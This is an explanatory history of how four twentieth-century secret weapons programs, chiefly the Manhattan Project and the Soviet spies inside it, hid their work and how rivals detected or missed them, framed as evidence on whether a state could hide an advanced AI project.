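# Historical secret megaprojects and how they were detected or missed

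## Four secret programs and what each had to hide

A secret megaproject is a state program that takes a large share of a country's weapons or science budget and whose existence or purpose the state hides from its rivals. Four such programs from the twentieth century have a substantial public record: the American Manhattan Project, Israel's reactor at Dimona, the Soviet biological weapons organization Biopreparat, and Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. Their histories are some of the best evidence on whether a state could hide a project of that size today, including one to build advanced AI.

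The Manhattan Project was the United States' program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The government kept the project secret from Germany and Japan, and from its ally, the Soviet Union.

Israel built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, began the effort in 1955, and France signed on as the main supplier in 1957. Israel wanted a deterrent against its Arab neighbors, but *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) argues that it hid the project mainly from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could have pressed France to cancel.

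Biopreparat developed biological weapons inside what looked like a civilian drug industry. The Soviet government set it up in the early 1970s, soon after signing a treaty against such weapons, so it had to hide the program's real work from the United States, Britain and the treaty's other parties. *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, quotes a White House finding that the wider Soviet weapons program violated the treaty until at least March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

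After Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq spent the rest of the 1980s trying to make bomb-grade uranium. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let international inspectors into its declared sites, so it had to hide the new uranium plants from them as well as from Israel and Western governments. The program came to light after the Gulf War of 1991.

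### The layers of a secret

A state with a secret project has several separate facts to protect:

- that the project exists;
- where it is;
- what it is for;
- how far it has got;
- how the technology works.

The four governments had different facts to guard. Nobody had built an atomic bomb in 1942, and the Manhattan Project had to protect all five. By the 1980s the basic principles of bomb design had been public for decades, so Iraq had less to protect under the last heading. Biopreparat operated openly as a drug-industry body and mainly had to hide its purpose.

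A state can fail to hide a project's existence and location but still keep its purpose in dispute, as Israel did at Dimona in 1960. When American diplomats asked about the construction site in September, an Israeli official gave the cover story that it was a textile plant. By the end of the year, the reactor dome had been photographed, the press had reported the news, and Ben-Gurion was saying that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only. In a formal estimate of 8 December, American analysts concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major aim.

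Israel protected one further fact for much longer, and its case shows that a state can regain secrecy it has lost. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes the agreement with France as the outer secret and a six-story underground plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel as the deeper one. The reactor could not supply a bomb without such a plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, report from a newly declassified document of December 1960 that one American committee of atomic intelligence specialists got this right at once. Every later American assessment that Burr and Cohen know of treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s, when Israel was already close to having a weapon.

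The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) concludes that a country with enough money and effort can hide the size and details of a nuclear program, but not all evidence that it exists. This conclusion is based on Iraq and on South Africa, which secretly assembled six bombs in the 1980s. It is plausible, but both programs eventually came to light, and a program that stayed completely hidden could not have been included.

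### First signal, recognition and detection lag

The first signal is the date a rival's intelligence service first held information pointing to the project. Recognition is the date that service concluded what the project was. The detection lag is the time from the start of work to recognition.

These dates are uncertain. The earliest known American reference to Dimona is from late July 1960, and recognition came with the December estimate, a little over four months later. But the US Intelligence Board then ordered a post-mortem, which found that the problem was poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' summary. If that is right, the first signal came before July and was in files that nobody had put together.

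The start of work is also open to argument, so a lag means little unless its starting event is given. The lag at Dimona was more than five years from Ben-Gurion's decision in 1955, more than three from the French agreement, and two or more from the excavation. The excavation is the fairest starting point for judging American photographers, who had little to look at before the digging began. The 1955 decision is better for judging how long Israel kept its secret.

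Separating the first signal from its recognition also helps to assign responsibility for a delay. A long wait for the first signal suggests that the state hid its project well or that nobody was looking, while a long gap between signal and recognition suggests that rivals misread the evidence they had.

### Two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, sustaining the reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Eight kilograms of plutonium would make a ball about nine centimeters across, which a state could hide almost anywhere. The plants that produce fissile material are much harder to hide, and there are two main kinds.

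The first route is enrichment. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are almost identical chemically, so most enrichment plants exploit their slight difference in mass. Each stage splits the uranium into two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. The richer stream goes through more stages until the uranium-235 share is high enough for a weapon, typically above 80 percent.

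Much of the bulk comes from how little uranium-235 natural uranium contains, about 0.71 percent. To collect 25 kilograms of it, a perfect plant would have to process about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and real plants need more because they fail to extract some of the uranium-235. The older methods also use a great deal of energy. Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. Calutrons, which the United States used in the Second World War and Iraq copied in the 1980s, separate beams of uranium ions with large magnets. Either kind of plant might give off enough heat for an outside observer to detect if it made around ten bombs' worth of uranium a year.

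The second route makes plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The yield is roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time makes about 10 kilograms a year. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons can run on natural uranium, so a state that builds one can skip enrichment. It still has to extract the plutonium by reprocessing the used fuel. Workers chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

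The Office of Technology Assessment judged that overhead infrared sensors should easily detect a reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts, large enough for at least one bomb a year, if it stands above ground and away from heavy industry. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments may detect 10 kilometers or more from even a small plant. In the same study, the office cited an estimate of $120 million to $300 million, in 1992 dollars, for the cheapest plutonium program, which would produce about a bomb's worth a year and make no attempt at secrecy. A full-scale program could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal open one, especially if it were secret and lacked outside expertise.

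The later steps leave fewer traces. A team can design a first bomb and test its explosives without a nuclear detonation, then assemble it in a small building. Most of the signs, such as imports of precision machine tools or guards around a factory, also have innocent explanations.

Gas centrifuges are the main exception to the rule about size. They separate uranium by spinning it at high speed, and they need much less space and power than diffusion plants or calutrons. The Office thought a country that already knew how to make centrifuges might conceivably build the capacity to produce 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year for only $2 million to $5 million, though a secret location would add substantially to the cost. Because the size of the plant depends on the method, a rival who looks only for diffusion plants and calutrons can miss a centrifuge plant.

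### Why biological weapons need no large plants

A few kilograms of anthrax bacteria could cause roughly as many casualties as hundreds or thousands of tons of chemical agent. Because bacteria multiply, a small facility could grow a militarily significant quantity within days, and the producers need nothing like an enrichment plant or a reactor.

Nearly all the equipment for making biological weapons is dual-use. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The research overlaps too, since developing a defensive vaccine takes the same knowledge and laboratory techniques as developing an offensive agent. The Office of Technology Assessment found no specific sign that unambiguously distinguishes the two, and it recommended particular emphasis on human sources.

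Turning germs into reliable weapons is harder to hide. Soldiers and engineers have to test sprays and munitions outdoors, where satellites may see them, although they can work at night or pass off a test as crop spraying. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, identified suspected Soviet sites, including a test ground on an island in the Aral Sea and a plant in Sverdlovsk that it linked to anthrax. It attributed the production sites to the Ministry of Defense, but weapons work at a nominally civilian institute was harder to detect.

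The Soviet program was nonetheless massive, with production lines and stockpiles. It was that large because of Soviet military ambitions, and a smaller program would have given outsiders even less to find.

### Treaties and inspectors

No treaty restricted nuclear weapons when the Manhattan Project began or when Israel started on Dimona. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but Israel has never joined.

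Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits. They aim to notice promptly if a bomb's worth of material goes missing.

As of 1993 the system had three large gaps. Countries outside the treaty did not have to open all their facilities to inspectors. A member could stockpile material under inspection, then withdraw from the treaty and keep it. Inspectors also had no general right to search for undeclared sites, which was the gap Iraq used. The IAEA could request a special inspection, but it first did so only in early 1993, to North Korea, which refused. By then the Office of Technology Assessment considered secret production a greater danger than theft from inspected plants. An additional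 protocol that the IAEA adopted in 1997 gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it allows work on dangerous agents for defensive and peaceful purposes and does not cover research. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

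Governments have argued for decades over whether to add inspections. The George H. W. Bush administration opposed them, arguing that dual-use plants have no distinctive features, that inspectors would miss hidden sites and so create false confidence, and that foreign teams might steal commercial and military secrets. Supporters conceded that inspectors could not reliably find a hidden laboratory, but they wanted a legal right to enter sites that intelligence had already marked as suspicious. They expected that even a modest risk of exposure would make cheating slower and more expensive. Biopreparat offers some support for both sides, since its plants were ambiguous in the way that worried opponents, and outsiders had no treaty right to enter them and ask questions.

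Two more states joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, bringing it to 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but procedural deadlock blocked agreement on stronger measures that year. Members were still negotiating compliance and verification in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), with a review conference due in 2027.

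### How rivals find out

Governments rely on intelligence where inspectors cannot go. *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six basic sources. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. Imagery includes photographs and radar pictures, and geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places. Measurement and signature intelligence covers physical traces, such as a reactor's heat or krypton in the air. Open-source intelligence draws on anything public, from newspapers to commercial databases. Human intelligence comes from people.

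Each kind of evidence reveals some parts of a secret better than others. A photograph can show where a building is and how construction is going, but a dual-use factory looks the same whatever its owners intend to do with it. Evidence of its purpose more often comes from documents or from someone who has worked inside.

Human sources don't have to be spies. According to the guide, most human intelligence is collected openly by people such as military attachés, and attachés photographed Dimona in 1960. The July report to the American embassy began when an Israeli oil executive mentioned the reactor to an American businessman, who told the diplomats that it was for generating power.

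## How the Manhattan Project was kept from the public, Congress and the enemy

The Manhattan Project was far too big to hide completely. Its contractors employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, about two years after the Army took charge. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), takes that figure from a once-secret personnel report, which also puts total hires at about 610,000 by the end of 1946. He estimates that some 485,000 of those hires came before the bombs fell in August 1945. Turnover was very high, averaging about 20 percent a month among construction workers at one site. Since the payroll never exceeded 125,310, at least 360,000 of the wartime hires must have been followed by a departure before the war ended, and the people who left still knew whatever they had seen.

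The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. Two industrial sites took about 80 percent of the money: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 percent, as Wellerstein (2013) notes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

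Security officers did not expect to keep the whole project secret. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, they thought it more realistic to protect its scientific ideas, industrial techniques and military purpose.

### Compartmentalization

Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information the job requires. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, called it "the very heart of security". His regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss each other's work.

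The Army applied the rule well beyond the laboratories. Engineers split plant blueprints so that no holder could see the overall design. Suppliers had to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At the Oak Ridge plant that used calutrons, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Many people on the project first learned what they had been working on from radio reports of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

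Scientists worked under similar limits. In June 1943 Groves agreed to rules for exchanges between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory that was developing the reactors. The agreement listed who could talk to each other and barred some subjects, including the timetable. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a specially chosen group leader visited Chicago.

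These rules hid the project's purpose from most of the workforce, but they were less effective against people whose jobs gave them a wide view of the work. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes several cases, including that of a confidential secretary at Oak Ridge who wrote to her uncle that the war would end quickly once "the product" was used, then dropped the letter on a bus. More seriously, some people with good technical access were Soviet spies.

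Compartmentalization also slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if the people who each held half of a key insight about uranium-235 had not been kept apart. Groves held that the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Szilard's figure is a guess, and Groves was defending his own policy. James Franck, another physicist who disliked the rule, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but called the wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price".

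### Remote sites and closed towns

Fences, passes and distance kept outsiders away from the machinery and limited what residents could tell them, but could not hide the sites from the neighbors. At Hanford the Army took over land, which forced many people to move and led to court cases. In the spring of 1943 the contractor, Du Pont, looked for housing for thousands of workers, and rumors and hostile newspaper stories followed. The officer in charge of the site and his staff gave talks at local service clubs to calm people.

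Los Alamos was more isolated, but thousands of local construction workers had built it, and its staff went shopping in Santa Fe. The former head of a boys' school on the site told the Army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project at Los Alamos. He said people had lost interest after several months of learning nothing more.

Anyone who lived nearby therefore knew that the project existed and where it was. Its purpose was much better hidden. Residents could see a guarded town and extensive construction, but the country was full of secret war plants, and nothing visible from the road suggested uranium.

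### Censorship of the press and the mail

Secrecy about uranium began before the Army was involved. In 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most American scientists to stop publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and correctly inferred that the research had become secret.

The Office of Censorship ran a voluntary code for newspapers and radio stations. On 28 June 1943 it asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, military uses of cyclotrons or heavy water, or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves and the head of Army intelligence had resisted the idea, fearing it might do more harm than good. The risk was real, since every editor in the country could learn from the notice that the government considered atomic energy sensitive.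 The two men relented when the Office insisted there was no other way to keep the subject out of print.

The Office also advised against total silence near the big plants, because people would notice if the local papers ignored the largest employer in the area. Groves says in the memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* that the Knoxville papers could carry items about Oak Ridge, mostly social notes. But the Army tried to keep Los Alamos out of the news entirely, and from late 1943 it regularly censored the mail there. Army staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

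Several leaks about the project reached newspapers. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Around the same time, Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system about secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

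Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, judges the worst breach to be a long article of 13 March 1944 by John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*. Raper had been on holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He gave its population as 5,000 to 6,000, named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and reported gossip that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work before passing it on. He also repeated stories of tremendous explosions. An enemy physicist who recognized Oppenheimer's name could have learned a lot from the article. But none of the local guesses that Raper passed on involved atomic energy. They included poison gas, explosives, and a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

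The Office of Censorship then stopped *Time* from running a related story. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The voluntary code had no penalties and worked mainly by limiting how far a story spread after publication.

### Hidden money and the members of Congress who asked

President Roosevelt first funded the project with discretionary money he controlled. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project before an appropriations committee. Bush expected the bomb to cost $400 million, a fifth of the eventual total.

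The War Department then drew on money that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and on the budget heading "Expediting Production". This got harder as costs rose. The project spent $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, according to totals that Groves's biographer, Robert Norris, posted below Wellerstein's article on the workforce. By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year and decided that they had to tell a few legislators why.

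On 18 February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went with Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see three leaders of the House of Representatives. Bush described the likely power of the weapon. The legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June. In the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress then approved $800 million under "expediting production". She searched the records of the floor debates and found no one who had questioned the item.

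The method hid what the money was for from the other members of Congress, but they were learning through the workforce that somebody was spending a great deal of it. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described this to Stimson in a February 1945 memo, the *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). With 120,000 people on the project, he wrote, members were hearing about it from their constituents, including stories of great waste, and were growing restless because they could find out nothing officially.

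A Senate committee on wartime waste, led by Harry Truman, decided to visit Hanford, but the War Department refused to allow it. Truman dropped the inquiry after Secretary of War Henry Stimson appealed to him, and learned the full details of the project only when he became president.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more stubborn. In February 1945, about a year after the War Department had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge, he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and criticized Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Stimson and a senior Republican then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promised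 visit to some of the outlying installations. In May, five members of the committee, including Engel, spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back satisfied.

The arrangement depended on the war. Most members accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and necessary. Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, later recalled seeing one of the informed members looking guilty while talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and no story appeared. Edmondson considers this account simplified, and notes that a reporter with a single source would have struggled to publish the story under wartime censorship anyway.

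### The 1,500 leaks

In late 1944 Groves commissioned an official record of the project, which the Department of Energy has published as the *Manhattan District History*. The volume on security lists more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The volume wrongly concludes that counterintelligence agents had prevented foreign spies from obtaining any substantial information.

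The sabotage figure is less alarming than it sounds, because agents investigated every fire and breakdown that had no obvious cause and never definitely traced one to the enemy. When someone drove nails into power cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. A Japanese balloon briefly shut down the Hanford reactors in March 1945 by hitting a power line, but it had apparently drifted there by chance.

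Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk, and some were not really leaks. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235 and contrasted it with the infinitely greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to *Startling Power*, a religious pamphlet that a Bible college in Chicago was distributing, and decided that it was harmless. The pamphlet quoted a Columbia University physicist on how plentiful uranium was. American newspapers had printed similar claims before the censorship began. A Montana paper said in 1941 that a pear-sized piece of uranium-235 could throw the Empire State Building into the air, but that separating enough of it was impossible.

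That old speculation helped the project, because a true rumor about uranium sounded much like the fantasies already circulating. The real leaks were also scattered. One person lost papers at a railway station, another talked about a building site, and a third mentioned a weapon that might end the war. Each leak revealed one part of the secret to a few people, most of whom had no reason to look for the rest.

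At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the country would use the atomic bomb. He said that the bomb needed only about ten pounds of uranium-235 and that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. He told investigators that he had worked this out from a 1942 lecture at Harvard, technical magazines, and the common knowledge among government travelers that there was a great secret project in Tennessee. If he was telling the truth, someone with a little scientific background could identify the project without access to secret documents. The leaks did not expose the project because no enemy service was collecting and comparing them.

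### What German intelligence learned

Germany picked up a few scraps of information about the project. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in German uranium research, had an informant in Switzerland who once reported that the Americans had built a new heavy water plant. This was broadly true, since the project built several. In August 1944 a German physics magazine reprinted a news item about American research on a uranium bomb, said to come from London by way of a Stockholm newspaper. The item made the absurd claim that five kilograms would blast a hole 40 kilometers in radius. Heisenberg and his colleague Otto Hahn both said later that they had not known of the item.

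In the summer of 1944, an aide to Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told Heisenberg of a message from Lisbon that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sought peace. Heisenberg recalled in 1964 that he had called this extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Making such a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort, and he could not imagine that the Americans had already made one. His accounts vary. In 1945 he told colleagues first that he had answered with a flat no, and later that he had answered yes.

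The Dresden report may have started with false messages from Groves. In June 1944 he was writing to Germany in the name of captured agents who had come through Portugal. His security staff wanted to report that no atomic work was going on. Groves preferred to admit to a small academic effort, and he named universities and people with no connection to the project. Wellerstein (2013), in *Little boxes of doom*, suggests that someone may have garbled these messages into a claim that the bomb was nearly ready. The evidence is only that the dates and the country match, and Lisbon was full of spies from both sides.

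The most informative document is a list of technical questions that Berlin sent in February 1945 to a radio station run by the FBI, which Berlin believed a free German agent was operating. Berlin asked where the Americans were making heavy water, how their laboratories shielded workers from neutrons, and what coatings they put on uranium rods. None of the questions was about enrichment, and whoever wrote them apparently did not know that the reactors at Hanford used graphite instead of heavy water. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, concludes that the questions probably came from people trying to build a reactor.

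Conversations after the war give the same impression. The British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. A few days earlier Walther Gerlach, who administered the uranium research, had said that all the information he received on enemy work was absurd. The transcripts are imperfect evidence, because the German originals are lost, the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and some barely spoke. But Samuel Goudsmit, who led the Allied mission that investigated the German program, also concluded that Germany had not known about the Allied work.

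### What Japanese intelligence learned

Japan came closer to detecting the project, by reasoning instead of spying. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), a navy committee that met between July 1942 and March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the United States nor Germany could finish one during the war. The committee thought Japan would need ten years, and disbanded.

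Late in the war, Japanese army radio monitors identified the unusual call signs of the American bomber unit that would drop the atomic bombs, according to a 2011 documentary by NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. EX-SKF's blog post *Japan's General Staff Office Knew About Hiroshima and Nagasaki Atomic Bombing* (2013) summarizes the documentary in detail. The monitors heard one of the call signs hours before the attack on Hiroshima, and again about five hours before Nagasaki, but their superiors did not warn either city. Before Hiroshima, the monitors could tell only that a special aircraft was coming. By 9 August the General Staff knew what such a plane might carry, so the army's commanders were responsible for the failure to warn Nagasaki.

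### Why neither country recognized the project

Disbelief almost fully explains why Japan did not uncover the Manhattan Project. The navy committee correctly guessed that the project existed, and its only mistake was to underestimate how fast American industry could move. Once the committee had ruled out a bomb during the war, Japan had little reason to use its scarce agents to find out more.

German scientists made a similar mistake. Germany gave up on building a bomb after Heisenberg expressed doubts to military leaders in June 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The scientists also believed that they were ahead of everyone else, and expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war. This belief gave Germany little reason to have its spies look for a nearly finished Allied bomb,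 which probably explains why the questions it gave them in February 1945 were so late and narrow.

Even if Germany had asked better questions, it had almost nobody in the United States to answer them. In 1942 it sent a Dutch engineer, Walter Koehler, partly to find out about atomic research. He gave himself up at the American consulate in Madrid on the way, and the FBI sent false reports to Hamburg in his name for the rest of the war. David Alan Johnson, in a popular account for Warfare History Network, repeats a later claim that Koehler was loyal to Germany all along and sent real reports by another route, though even in that version he never obtained any atomic secrets. Some writers' claim that two German agents who landed in late 1944 were seeking information about the bomb is based on a ghostwritten memoir by one of them, and his own statement to the FBI does not support it.

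Allied counterintelligence is part of the reason Germany and Japan learned so little. The FBI controlled agents' radios, so it could send Berlin false reports and see what Berlin wanted to know. But Koehler turned himself in, and inside the project the security staff mostly dealt with leaks after they happened. The Soviet Union got agents past the same guards, clearances and censors, so those defenses cannot be the main reason.

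## How Soviet intelligence got inside the Manhattan Project

Soviet intelligence first learned about the atomic bomb from Britain. According to Atomic Archive, the MAUD Committee, a secret group of British scientists, drafted a report in July 1941 arguing that a large enough piece of purified uranium-235 could sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, was then working for Lord Hankey, a British minister. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an essay on a researcher's own website, he began copying secret documents for Moscow after it sent out a questionnaire on atomic weapons that summer.

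Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, distrusted such reports. He suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into expensive, useless research, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Cairncross's papers, and later a source inside the British bomb project, removed some of his doubts. In 1942 the Soviet leadership decided to find out whether it could build a bomb.

The physicist Georgii Flerov had no access to this intelligence. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and he expected American physicists to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he looked through recent foreign journals and found no response. He also noticed that American papers on fission had stopped. That spring he wrote to Stalin that the work must have become secret, and urged him to start a Soviet project.

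He was right about the cause. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, describes how physicists tried to agree to stop publishing in the spring of 1939. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and most papers kept appearing for another year, until the National Research Council's committee intervened.

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that the Americans had something to hide, but not how large the project was or whether it would work. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that there was an American bomb project. This probably gives Flerov too much credit, since Moscow already had documents from London. But his evidence was independent of those documents and would have been hard to dismiss as a British trick.

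### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1941 he began working on British bomb research under Rudolf Peierls, another refugee. Once he understood what the work was for, he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, asking a fellow German communist to put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

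He arrived in New York in late 1943 with a British scientific mission, and Soviet state security, later called the KGB, took him over from the GRU. He was one of three Britons with full access to the research on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he stayed until June 1946.

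His main subject there was implosion, which uses a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs away. The plutonium bomb needed it because plutonium from a reactor would start reacting too early in a simpler design that fired one piece of metal into another. Fuchs helped to solve this problem and passed on the solution. By his own later account, he gave the Soviet Union:

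- a sketch of the implosion bomb with its important dimensions;
- the design of the initiator, the small neutron source at its center;
- the critical masses of plutonium and uranium-235;
- the theory of the diffusion plant;
- rough American production rates, from which Moscow could estimate the size of the stockpile.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July. Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia, carried Fuchs's papers to Soviet officials in New York.

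Fuchs took small sums for expenses, but he spied out of conviction. When Peierls visited him in custody in 1950 and asked why he had done it, Fuchs said that atomic knowledge "should not be the private property of any one country". Codebreakers had identified him in the summer of 1949. He confessed to a British interrogator the following January and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence.

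### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard in 1944. At 18, he was the project's youngest physicist. He helped measure the critical mass of uranium, then worked on implosion experiments and eventually led a small team.

That October he went to New York on leave and walked into the offices of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company. An employee gave him the name of a journalist who, unknown to Hall, worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall gave the journalist a report on the laboratory, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb. He later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and of ways to purify plutonium. Moscow could therefore compare accounts of the same weapon from two physicists, neither of whom knew about the other.

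Hall said in 1998 that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb, which he feared could turn the United States into a menace. The Army revoked his clearance in June 1946 because of his mail, not for spying. Censors had found left-wing publications and a letter from his sister-in-law jokingly asking for one of the things that went up with a big bang.

In January 1950 American codebreakers read a Soviet telegram that gave Hall's real name. FBI agents questioned him in March 1951, but he was never charged. The telegram was the only evidence against him. Officials doubted a court would accept it, and they did not want to reveal that they could read Soviet messages. The journalist Dave Lindorff, who obtained Hall's FBI file, argues that the Air Force also blocked the case to protect Hall's brother, its leading missile designer. The public learned of Hall's role only in 1995.

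### Three soldiers with technical jobs

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, started at Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. He made molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus an implosion. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a group of Soviet spies in New York. Greenglass did not know what he was helping to build until his wife told him, after the Rosenbergs had enlisted her to recruit him.

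David Greenglass gave Harry Gold sketches of the molds, a diagram of the bomb, and a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. He believed in the cause, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought money may have mattered to him too. He took $850 while he was spying and another $5,000 in 1950, with instructions to flee. He was arrested that June, after Gold had confessed.

Oscar Seborer had studied electrical engineering at Ohio State University before he joined the Army. He worked at Oak Ridge, then moved to Los Alamos in December 1944. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) traces his jobs through the laboratory's records. He was in a group that developed the circuits for setting off all the bomb's detonators at the same instant. His superiors twice lent him to the team preparing for Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945.

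Nobody has established what Seborer passed on. Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who handled him for the Soviets, later told a friend that Seborer had given them "the formula for the 'A' bomb". According to a 1947 message from Moscow, Seborer had supplied information on the bomb, but his group had hardly been used. The *New York Times* reported in January 2020 that he had probably known more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr disagrees, and makes the better case. Seborer would have known the firing circuit well, and perhaps something about assembling the weapon, but very little about plutonium, uranium or the physics of implosion. Carr rates his access as about equal in value to Greenglass's.

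Seborer's motive was political. All five children in his family were drawn to the Communist Party, and *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identifies two of his brothers as members of the same spy group.

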